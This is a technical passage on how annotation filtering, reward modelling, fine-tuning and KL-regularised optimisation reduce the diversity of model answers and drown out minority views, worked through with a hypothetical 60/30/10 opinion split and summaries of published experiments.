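In preference optimisation, people compare answers instead of labelling comments, but developers still often remove disagreement before training. Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, is an unusually well-documented example. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three to five annotators to rate each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if these differed by more than 2 points, because this suggested that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something. For the remaining pairs, they used the rounded average of the three ratings as the final rating.

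Suppose five annotators give ratings of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3. The procedure keeps 2, 2 and 1, averages them to 1.67 and records a 2, meaning that the second answer is better. This turns a 60/40 split into a clear preference with no dissent. Wang and colleagues report a very high agreement score of 0.89 and give this filtering as one of the reasons.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether dissenting ratings are mostly mistakes, using the unfiltered ratings of HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series, and of another dataset, MultiPref. Annotators preferred different answers in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs where all the preferences were slight. The researchers checked a sample of these disagreements by hand and found errors in only 24% and 14% of them respectively. Length was a more common cause, at 44% and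 38%, and a case could have several causes. So most of the disagreement that filtering removes from these datasets was legitimate, but much of it was about whether an answer should be short or have headings. MultiPref annotators also disagreed about safety and refusals. These figures don't show how often filtering removes the views of a moral or political minority.

Developers can skip the filtering and train the reward model on every comparison. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the proportions into rewards. If A wins a share P of its comparisons with B, rearranging the model's formula gives a reward gap of

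r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)).

If annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. From this number alone, a developer can work out the size of the split but not whether people disagree with each other or are each undecided. The gap would be 0.41 if 60% of people always chose A and 40% always chose B, if every person were undecided and chose A on six occasions out of ten, or if half the population chose A 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time.

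Voting before training makes the gap larger. If panels of five vote on many pairs of this kind, A wins the majority about 68% of the time, and the gap grows to ln(0.683/0.317), or about 0.77. How strongly either gap affects the finished model depends on the later optimisation.

Reward models also do poorly at identifying contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained one on average scores from HelpSteer2, where people rate helpfulness from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a preference, and by 1.34 points when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. Models that learned from every annotator and predicted a range of scores were better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones.

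Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected much denser ratings for *Artificial Hivemind*, a study better known for finding that different models give similar answers. They had 25 people judge every item for 50 open-ended prompts from real users, which produced 18,750 ratings of single answers (15 answers per prompt) and 12,500 comparisons (10 pairs per prompt). They then compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, 6 leading reward models and 4 models acting as judges. The models' scores correlated substantially less with the human ratings for answers on which people disagreed most and for answers that people rated as similar in quality.

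Some of this drop would occur even with a perfect scorer. Answers of similar quality have similar average ratings, which leaves little variation to predict, and an average of 25 ratings is less precise when the ratings vary widely. Comparing scores with an average is also a limited test of pluralism, because even a reward model that predicted the average perfectly would not show who liked which answer.

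### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that a sufficiently flexible standard reward model, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the other options.

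Suppose that in the imaginary country, supporters of A (no compulsory voting) and supporters of B (compulsory voting in all elections) would both accept C (compulsory voting only in national elections) as a second choice. Supporters of C prefer B to A.

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 70% | – | 55% |
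| B | 40% | – | 30% | 35% |

Only 10% of people rank C first, yet it finishes close behind A and far ahead of B, which three times as many people rank first. If first choices were split 52/38/10 instead, C would come first with 55% against 52% for A, although a majority would still prefer A to either alternative. A pooled reward therefore favours positions that many people rank fairly high, so the largest group's position doesn't always score highest, nor the smallest group's lowest. A sizeable minority's position can score poorly if everyone else ranks it last.

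The Borda count also does not measure how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10 points, mentioning it brings an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but the reward model learns to leave it out because 80% prefer that. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They add that giving more weight to intense preferences could be dangerous, since extremists have them too. Annotators who understood the rule could also gain by lying. Supporters of B in the 60/30/10 country, for instance,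 could pretend that C was their first choice. C's average would then rise from 55% to 70% and overtake A's 60%, so they would get their second choice instead of their last.

Their remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The range was wide where the two aims conflicted. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A version of the new model that scored each answer by the bottom of its range did so 13% of the time. Scoring this way is useful against harmful requests, but on compulsory voting it would penalize any answer that some people love and others hate, and would probably favor one that nobody minds.

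### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, ask how much a particular group loses when developers pool everyone's preferences. They define a group's *alignment gap* as the difference between two scores, both measured by that group's own reward. One is the score of the best model for that group alone, and the other is the score of the model trained on the pooled reward. Under certain assumptions about the reward model, they prove that

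alignment gap ≥ λ ε (1 − η) / (64 β² L D²).

Here η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how far its preferences differ from those of other groups. The gap has a higher minimum for small or unusual groups. β is the strength of the KL penalty, and a stronger penalty lowers the minimum because it keeps all the models close to the starting model. λ, L and D are constants that describe the reward model and the language model. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, since a single reward can't serve every distinct group as well as its own reward would. The result is modest, because any single model will disappoint somebody if groups want incompatible things, however developers train it.

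Their alternative borrows from egalitarian ethics and maximises the reward of whichever group is worst off:

maximise over π: min over groups u of (average reward of π for u) − β × KL(π, starting model).

Developers rarely know who belongs to which group, so the method first finds the groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best explains their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats these last two steps. The language model then trains on the reward of the group that is currently doing worst.

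In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short. A larger experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 acting as the annotators. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. In tests against the original model, the language model trained on this uneven data with a single reward won 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The max-min model won 57.5% of the time by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's.

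These results show that pooling can fail a minority badly, and that fixing this may do the majority little harm. But the annotators were simulated and had two distinct preferences that are easy to satisfy together. A film review can be both positive and short, but an answer can't argue both for and against compulsory voting in the same way. Suppose each group gets a reward of 1 when the model argues for its position and 0 otherwise. Without a KL penalty, the max-min solution is to argue for A, B and C a third of the time each, whatever their support in the country. C, with 10% support, would get as much of the model's output as A, with 60%. If a fourth group appeared with 1% support, every group would get a quarter. Wu and Bodhwani describe the same problem with any method that weights groups equally, since dividing one perspective into two can increase its influence without anyone changing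 their mind.

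## What a model learns from one sampled answer per question

A developer who distrusts majority votes and pooled rewards could pick one citizen at random for each prompt and use that person's answer as the reference. In the imaginary country, about 60% of the references on compulsory voting would then argue for A, 30% for B and 10% for C. Going by the mathematics of fine-tuning, a model trained on this dataset should learn to express more than one position, even though each prompt has only one reference.

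### The target of training

Maximising log π(y | x), as SFT does, is the same as minimising the *cross-entropy*, −ln π(y | x). This is 0 if the model gives the reference a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Suppose for simplicity that A, B and C are the only possible answers. Let p stand for their shares among citizens and q for their shares in the model's answers. Since a random reference is A with probability p_A, and so on, the expected loss is

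L(q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = H(p) + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The first term is the entropy of public opinion, which training can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in the KL penalty. It is 0 when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each of the three positions exactly as often as people in the country hold it.

| Model's answers (A/B/C) | Expected loss, random references | Expected loss, majority references |
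|---|---|---|
| 33/33/33 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 60/30/10 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 90/8/2 | 1.21 | 0.11 |
| 100/0/0 | infinite | 0 |

The last column shows what happens if the developer always uses the majority's answer as the reference. Every reference is then A, and the loss falls until the model never gives B or C. Both datasets have one reference per prompt and differ only in how the developer chooses it.

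Random references don't favour the majority answer because rare references move the model further, which exactly offsets their rarity. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that a training step on one reference raises that answer's score inside the model by 1 minus its current probability, and lowers each other answer's score by that other answer's own probability. If the model already gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a C reference raises C's score by 0.9, while an A or B reference lowers it by 0.1. C is the reference a tenth of the time, so the average change in its score is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.

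### Too few prompts and too many passes

That calculation averages over all the references the developer might have drawn, but the developer draws only one per question. If the dataset contains a single question about compulsory voting, the model is trained on only one position and can learn the split only from similar prompts. With n similar prompts, the chance that no reference supports C is 0.9ⁿ. At n = 10, C is missing 35% of the time, appears once, matching its 10% share, 39% of the time, and appears more than once the other 26%. It takes 29 prompts to bring the chance that C is missing below 5%.

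These errors cancel out across many topics, since a view with 10% support is missing from some topics and too common in others. But someone who asks about one topic still gets the error on that topic.

Repeated passes over the data narrow the model's answers further. Li and colleagues trained their models on the same examples three times, which is not unusual. On the second pass, the model sees the same person's answer again instead of a new citizen's, so it can lower its loss by memorising which answer goes with which prompt. Suppose a model starts at 60/30/10 and takes three large steps on a single reference for A. Under the update rule above, with a step size of 1, its answers go to 74/18/7, then 81/13/6, then 85/10/5. Li and colleagues note that nothing in the loss stops this before every alternative is close to zero. They consider the problem less serious in pretraining, where the data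 are vast, than in fine-tuning, where they are limited.

After those three steps, B has lost two thirds of its share and C only half, because each step lowers each other answer's score in proportion to that answer's probability. So when a model memorises a majority answer, the smallest position doesn't necessarily lose the largest fraction of its share. Real networks may not follow this pattern, because they use the same parameters for many answers.

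### More answers or more prompts

If one answer is a noisy sample of opinion, an obvious remedy is to collect several. Amin and colleagues work out when this is a better use of money than collecting new prompts. For any fixed model, they show that the variance of the average training loss has two parts:

variance = V_x / N_p + V_y|x / (N_p K).

Here N_p is the number of prompts and K the number of answers to each. V_x measures how much the loss varies from prompt to prompt, and V_y|x how much it varies among answers to the same prompt. Adding answers per prompt reduces only the variance that comes from V_y|x. If V_x is 1 and V_y|x is 0.75, for example, then 1,000 prompts give a variance of 0.00175 with one answer each and about 0.00138 with two, and no number of answers can bring it below 0.001. The expected loss stays the same, so extra answers drawn at random make the estimate of public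 opinion less noisy without changing the target.

For a fixed budget, the best number of answers per prompt is

K* = √( (V_y|x / V_x) × (C_p / C_r) ),

where C_p is the cost of a prompt and C_r the cost of an answer. Amin and colleagues tested this formula on artificial data with three equally common modes, where they could calculate the right result. A prompt cost four times as much as an answer, and the formula recommended about 5.3 answers per prompt. The trained models did best with six to eight.

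They then estimated the variances for four real datasets and measured how a second random answer affected Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The loss in the table is the average cross-entropy per token on reference answers the model had not seen.

| Dataset | V_y\|x / V_x | K* if a prompt costs ten times as much as an answer | Loss, one answer | Loss, two answers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
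| CodeContests (programming) | 1.10 | 3.3 | 0.792 | 0.712 | 10.1% |
| Gold (instructions) | 0.75 | 2.7 | 1.556 | 1.515 | 2.6% |
| Nectar (dialogue) | 0.12 | 1.1 | 0.909 | 0.893 | 1.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 0.14 | 1.2 | 1.052 | 1.038 | 1.3% |

The gains are largest where the theory predicts, but there are only four datasets, and the last two are not in the predicted order. A developer can't collect 1.2 answers per prompt and has to choose one or two. An appendix shows that two answers are better than one only if the variance ratio exceeds 2C_r / C_p, which is 0.2 at these prices. For Nectar and UltraFeedback, the developer should therefore buy new prompts rather than second answers.

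Amin and colleagues also raised the number of answers from 1 to 16 on Gold for seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The loss fell with each increase for every model, by 0.07 to 0.16 in total. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it fell from 1.556 to 1.441, which makes each token of an unseen reference about 12% more probable on average.

Part of this gain may come from having more distinct training examples rather than several answers to one question. All the runs used the same prompts and number of training steps, so a model with one answer per prompt trained on its few examples many times, while a model with 16 trained on far more distinct text. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of multiple references, which would require comparing 16 answers to each of 800 prompts with one answer to each of 12,800 prompts.

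The models did not become more varied either. As the number of random answers rose from 1 to 16, the semantic diversity of Llama's output on Gold fell from 0.301 to 0.287. Its answers came slightly closer to the unseen references, with similarity rising from 0.786 to 0.803. But a reward model's score for the best of 16 outputs dropped from 10.6 to 8.3, perhaps because much smaller language models had written Gold's references, and a model that fits its references better also picks up their faults.

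These figures all measure fit to reference answers, not coverage of moral or political views. The loss can fall because a model has learned the length and style of the references. V_y|x has the same limitation. If a model assigns the same probability to an essay for compulsory voting and an essay against it, the two have the same loss and add nothing to V_y|x, although they contradict each other.

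### The same question in other words

Large datasets often contain the same request many times in different words. If 10,000 prompts fall into 1,000 groups of paraphrases, a model effectively trains on about ten answers to each underlying question, even though every prompt has only one. Amin and colleagues call this implicit multi-response training. This effect is the best reason to think one reference per prompt does less harm in a very large dataset than in a small one.

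The test used MOSAIC-1K, a collection of 1,000 tasks in programming, reasoning, creative writing and advice. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote four versions of each prompt and four answers to each version. Training on one prompt with one answer gave a loss of 1.691. One prompt with four answers gave 1.622, and four paraphrases with one distinct answer each gave 1.616, so paraphrasing the prompt worked as well as repeating it.

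Amin and colleagues conclude that paraphrases help when they have different answers, but their figures support this only weakly. Four paraphrases with nearly identical answers lowered the loss to 1.630, achieving about four fifths of the improvement that distinct answers produced. Most of the benefit apparently came from having more examples. On compulsory voting, paraphrases would teach a model the 60/30/10 split only if a different random citizen answered each one. If one contractor or one language model answers them all, the dataset may contain ten versions of the case for A.

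The same can happen with explicit references. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), whose purpose is unrelated to pluralism, pairs each prompt with several references that differ in wording but must have the same meaning. A dataset built this way has many references per prompt but no stance diversity.

### Keeping the highest-scoring answer

Developers often generate many candidate answers and train on the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n*. Suppose a model writes n answers about compulsory voting, arguing for A, B and C at the country's rates, and the scorer rates any case for A above any case for B, and any case for B above any case for C. The winner argues for A if any candidate does, so A's share of the references is 1 − 0.4ⁿ. The bias grows with the number of candidates, as A's share rises from 60% with one to 97%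 with four and practically 100% with 16.

Amin and colleagues prove that the bias persists with much less extreme scorers. They assume that one mode dominates the highest scores, meaning that if a share s of its answers pass a sufficiently high threshold, at most a share s^(1+γ) of any other mode's answers pass it, for some fixed positive γ. With γ = 1, 1,000 candidates, and a threshold that 0.7% of the A answers pass, about 4 of the 600 A answers will pass. The expected number is at most 0.015 for the 300 B answers (0.007² × 300) and 0.005 for the 100 C answers, so the winner is very likely an A. With more candidates, the developer can set the threshold higher, and the expected number of answers from other modes that pass it shrinks towards zero. Given some technical conditions on the training updates, the average update then approaches the one that A answers alone would produce.

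The favoured mode may not be the majority position. If the best-scoring arguments happen to be for C, C eventually takes over despite its 10% support. If scores don't depend on position at all, best-of-n leaves the split at 60/30/10. The harm to minority views therefore depends on the scorer, and the proof doesn't show how often real scorers favour one side of a moral question.

On Gold, training on the single best answer instead of a random one raised the loss from 1.556 to 1.602 and cut semantic diversity from 0.301 to 0.259, while the best reward score rose from 10.6 to 13.0. On CodeContests, models trained on the two best answers solved 19% of problems within 16 attempts, against 17% for models trained on two random answers. That is a difference of two problems out of 100, but selection is still reasonable for code because a developer who wants working programs has no reason to preserve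 the share of broken ones.

Amin and colleagues describe a selection procedure that aims for variety by picking answers unlike those it has already picked, and prove that under ideal conditions it takes one answer from every mode before repeating any. If it picked three answers on compulsory voting, it would take one each for A, B and C, so C would get a third of the references even though only a tenth of the public holds that position. Picking six answers for A, three for B and one for C would match the public's proportions and remove the random variation of sampling. That requires knowing which position each answer takes, and similarity scores often don't show this.

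### Conversations and next words

Chatbot researchers raised the single-reference problem before ChatGPT existed. In *Multi-Referenced Training for Dialogue Response Generation*, Zhao and Kawahara (2021) noted that the field had taken its methods from machine translation, where one reference is often enough because good translations of a sentence resemble each other. In conversation, "I like cheese" can lead to "Me too", "I find it disgusting" or "What type of cheese?". They argued that training with one reference treats the first recorded reply as having a probability of 1 and all others as having 0. This correctly describes the data for one conversation, but over many similar conversations with randomly drawn replies, the expected target is still the true distribution. The difficulty is learning that distribution efficiently from few examples.

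Zhao and Kawahara used a fine-tuned GPT-2 to generate up to 100 replies for each conversation in a dataset of everyday dialogues, then trained a much smaller network on them. An automatic judge rated the network's replies 3.42 out of 5 after training on the one human reply, 3.61 with one machine-written reply, 3.82 with five and 3.89 with 100. Human judges also preferred the version trained on 100 references to the one trained on a single human reply, scoring them 68% and 60% for sensible and specific replies. As on Gold, more references made the answers better by some measures without making them more varied. The network used 7,267 distinct word pairs with five references and 6,794 with 100.

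Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) tested the theory more closely in *Learning to vary*, using 55 English passages. At each of 2,687 points in these texts, about 40 people had guessed the next word. The researchers trained models on the original word, the most common guess, or all the guesses. They measured the distance between the model's answer distribution and the human one by adding up the differences in share and halving the total. On this measure, a model that answers 90/8/2 is 0.30 away from a country split 60/30/10.

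| Training target | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The author's word | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| The most common guess | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Two halves of the human group compared | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on all the guesses worked best, as the theory predicts. Surprisingly, training on the most common guess worked far better than training on the author's word, even though the most common guess is a biased target. Groot and colleagues suggest that this is because the majority answer draws on 40 people, while the author's word is a single observation. With about 2,000 training examples, the noise in single answers apparently did more harm than the bias of a vote. The author's word is also not quite a random draw, since writers choose words differently from readers who guess them.

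For GPT-2, 16 randomly chosen guesses per context were enough for most of the improvement. The training made the larger model worse at factual questions with one right answer.

### Changing the loss

Other researchers keep the single reference and change how strongly the model learns from it. Li and colleagues' method, GEM, takes most of the probability it adds to the reference from the strongest rival answers, and lowers the weak ones less than ordinary cross-entropy does. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and trains on a reference for B. Cross-entropy lowers C's score by 0.10, while GEM lowers it by about 0.05 at the setting they used (β = 0.7).

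They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with both losses. The entropy of the model's output was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. The two models did about equally well on first attempts at programming problems, with 32.6% and 32.7% correct. Given 100 attempts, the GEM model solved 82.5% of problems and the cross-entropy model solved 75.5%, so the extra variety included useful solutions. The GEM model also lost less of what it had learned in pretraining, with an average drop of 0.3 points on six standard tests, compared with 1.5 for the cross-entropy model.

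Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the narrowing to models forgetting what they learned in pretraining and neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. The paper addresses the neglect of rare patterns with *focal loss*, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well, and combines it with GEM in a method called TOFU. The results below are for short stories by a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters. Overlap runs from 0 to 100, and a language model rated quality from 0 to 5.

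| Training | Overlap in wording | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| Cross-entropy | 22.5 | 4.8 |
| Focal loss | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 |

All four trained versions used the same references, so the number of references can't explain the differences between them. A large part of the lost variety, at least in wording, depends on how strongly training pushes the model towards each reference. TOFU also came first on NoveltyBench, a test that counts answers with different meanings. The quality column is necessary because a fifth method cut the overlap to 3.7 while its quality fell to 2.5, well below the base model's.

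None of these losses makes a model match public opinion. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM is equivalent to cross-entropy with a rescaled output distribution, and that its ideal result is proportional to p^β. With random references from the imaginary country and β = 0.7, this gives about 53/32/15 for A, B and C, which overstates C by half. If every reference supports A, the ideal result is still 100/0/0. GEM approaches that result more slowly, so the model keeps more of the probability that pretraining happened to give B and C.

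### Tests on contested questions

The decisive experiment would train copies of one base model on the same contested prompts and the same number of examples, but with different references for each prompt: one random answer, the majority's answer, or several random answers. Researchers would then count the different positions in each model's answers. A limited search found no such experiment, though one may exist.

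The nearest substitute uses multiple-choice surveys. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to predict how groups such as Southerners or Democrats had answered. They measured its errors on other questions by what share of the predicted answers would have to move along the scale, and how far, to match the group's real answers. A move from "very likely" to "very unlikely" counts for more than one to "somewhat likely".

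| Training target | Distance from real answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.173 |
| Each group's most common answer | 0.163 |
| Single answers, repeated in proportion to their frequency (50 copies) | 0.110 |
| The same (100 copies) | 0.107 |
| The full distribution | 0.106 |

Training on the most common answer barely helped, and a second set of questions from another polling organisation gave the same ranking. In the middle rows, every training example has exactly one answer, yet the model learned the distribution almost as well as when trained on the real percentages. This fits the derivation, in which single references do no harm if the same question comes up often enough with representative answers.

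Training on individual decisions can also shift a model's moral choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on 3,960 human decisions about which of two patients should receive a transplant. After training, the models favoured the patient who drank less about as often as people did, which they had not done before. However, the comparison is between models before and after training, and choosing between two patients is much simpler than writing an argument.

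Suh and colleagues did not train a model on one randomly drawn answer per question, and neither the derivation nor the other experiments settle how well such a model would have done. Its target would have been right on average. But Groot and colleagues' single words had nearly the same advantage and did worse than the majority's guess. On a dataset of a few thousand questions, random answers might therefore have done worse than a majority vote, even though the vote discards every minority answer.

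## How reward optimisation concentrates answers

Fine-tuning on the answers of randomly chosen citizens would, on average, move a model towards the country's 60/30/10 split on compulsory voting. Training for reward, however, can make even a model that already matches this split exactly argue for A nearly every time, and a short derivation shows why.

### The target under a KL penalty

Let pᵢ be each position's share of the starting model's answers, qᵢ its share after training, and rᵢ its reward. Training with a KL penalty of strength β maximises

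J(q) = Σ qᵢ rᵢ − β Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

Now define a distribution q* by

q*ᵢ = pᵢ exp(rᵢ / β) / Z, where Z = Σ pⱼ exp(rⱼ / β).

Z only makes the shares add up to one. Taking logarithms gives rᵢ = β ln(q*ᵢ / pᵢ) + β ln Z, and substituting this into J leaves

J(q) = β ln Z − β Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / q*ᵢ).

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between q and q*, which is smallest when they are equal, so q* is the optimum. In a perfectly trained model, each answer's share is therefore its starting share multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the shares sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) compares this to updating a belief, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. DPO has the same target distribution because Rafailov and colleagues derived the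 method from this formula.

For a starting model that matches the country, the optimum is as follows.

| Rewards for A, B and C | β | Optimal answers (A/B/C, %) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | any | 60/30/10 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.9 | 1 | 62/28/9 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1 | 80/15/5 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.02 | 99.6/0.3/0.1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 99.997/0.002/0.001 |

In the first row, all three positions get the same factor, so their probabilities stay the same. A reward model that scores the case for C as highly as the case for A therefore does not raise C above 10%. In the middle rows, a gap of a tenth of a point barely matters at β = 1 and almost eliminates B and C at β = 0.02, because the result depends on the gap divided by β. The last row represents an answer key that rewards only answers matching a reference for A.

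B and C lose the same fraction of their shares in every row because they have the same reward. The formula does not penalise an answer for being rare. If C scored 1 and the others 0.9, C's share would rise from 10% to 23% at β = 0.1 and to 94% at β = 0.02.

### Collapse as the correct solution

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that diversity collapse usually results from the objective developers choose. With common settings, the best possible solution to that objective has a single mode, although researchers often blame collapse on poor exploration or imperfect optimisation. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as a rival that was equally likely before training.

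They also examine a popular remedy, reversing the direction of the KL penalty. The usual penalty averages over the trained model's answers, while the *forward* version averages over the starting model's, and many researchers expect it to keep more modes. Its optimum is q*ᵢ = β pᵢ / (Λ − rᵢ), where Λ is chosen so that the shares add up to one. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.9 and β = 0.02, this gives shares of about 93/5/2, much less concentrated than the 99.6/0.3/0.1 under the usual penalty. But reversing the penalty doesn't remove the problem. At β = 0.001, A still reaches 99.6%, and equal rewards again leave the starting shares unchanged.

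Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) cite the same formula as proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, they train one model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical reasoning and another to detect them. They point out that exp(r/β) is always positive, so every answer that the starting model could give keeps some probability. This is true, but whether it rules out collapse depends on what counts as collapse. In the last row of the table, C appears in about one answer in 130,000, too rarely for any user to notice. Juneja and colleagues also note that the optimum concentrates on the highest rewards as the penalty weakens. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a model diverse only if all high-reward answers have high probability.

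### When the rewards are equal

The formula predicts that equally rewarded answers keep their starting proportions, but in real training one answer can displace the others. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. All but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred. The optimum would preserve that preference, so a run that settles on 2 cannot be at the optimum, and something in the training process must also narrow the answers.

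Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on a simplified model of training. In this model, an answer's internal score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose 60% of a model's answers argue well for A, 30% argue well for B and 10% are unreadable, and readable answers get a reward of 1 while unreadable ones get 0. The average reward is 0.9, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.1. But A's score rises at a rate of 0.06 and B's at 0.03, so A's lead grows even though the rewards are equal. The drift slows as the unreadable answers disappear and the advantages shrink.

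Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling the resulting collapse inevitable and saying that a KL penalty merely softens it, because their derivation leaves the penalty out. With a penalty and enough training, the optimum still has two A answers for every B. Without one, any mixture of A and B earns the maximum reward, and nothing pulls the model back once it has drifted. Their argument is therefore most relevant to recipes such as Olmo 3's, which drop the penalty.

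The number of ways to reach an answer can have a similar effect. In a small grid world, Sinha and colleagues placed two equally rewarded destinations, one with 35 routes to it and the other with seven. The standard algorithm found both early on but ended up going to the one with 35 routes nearly every time. A position with many familiar arguments might gain a similar advantage over one with few, though the experiment did not involve text.

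### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a reward model that measures people's preferences perfectly. If 51% of labellers prefer one answer and 49% another, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is only ln(51/49), or about 0.04. A model trained without the penalty should still give the first answer every time. With the penalty, it reproduces the 51/49 split if β is 1 and the starting model gives the two answers equal probability, but generally not otherwise.

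A starting model that already reflects public opinion does not satisfy that condition. Suppose the rewards are the logarithms of the country's shares, so that exp(r) gives 60/30/10, and the starting model also answers 60/30/10. At β = 1, the optimum counts public opinion twice by multiplying each share by itself, which gives 36 to 9 to 1, or about 78/20/2. B loses about a third of its share and C nearly four fifths, so here the smallest position does lose the largest fraction of its share. At β = 0.1, A reaches 99.95%.

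Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case in which the trained model practically ignores minority preferences. This can happen even at β = 1 if the starting model strongly favours one answer. If that model gives two answers probabilities of 99% and 1%, and people are evenly divided between them, training leaves those probabilities unchanged. Even if 70% of people preferred the second answer, the first would still have a probability of about 98%.

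To see how common this is, they sampled pairs of answers from two models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. Within a pair, the starting model's relative probabilities were very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so falls quickly with length. This length effect weakens the evidence about opinions, because a long essay for B may be far less probable than a short one for A even if the model argues for B half the time. B's share is the total probability of all the texts that support it.

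Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy. The model then maximises Σ qᵢ rᵢ − Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, and by the same derivation its optimum is proportional to exp(r), which does not depend on the starting model. The rewards in the last example would give exactly 60/30/10. But the starting model also kept the text coherent, since nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish and a reward model may not score them sensibly. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, which measures how surprising each token is, was 2,344 with the new method and about 7 with the ordinary penalty.

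Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to answers that are reasonably probable under the starting model, and keep a KL-style penalty for the rest. They measured the mismatch between the trained model's relative probabilities for pairs of answers and the reward model's preferences, where 0 is a perfect match. The mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The data were general chat preferences rather than opinion surveys, and the reward model used for comparison may itself misrepresent people. Matching preferences is also a poor goal for questions with a right answer.

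### Typicality bias

Annotators can introduce reward gaps between equally good answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, identify *typicality bias*, annotators' tendency to favour familiar text, which they connect to established findings in cognitive psychology. They report finding this bias in preference datasets and argue that it is central to the loss of diversity, whereas other researchers attribute the loss to the algorithm.

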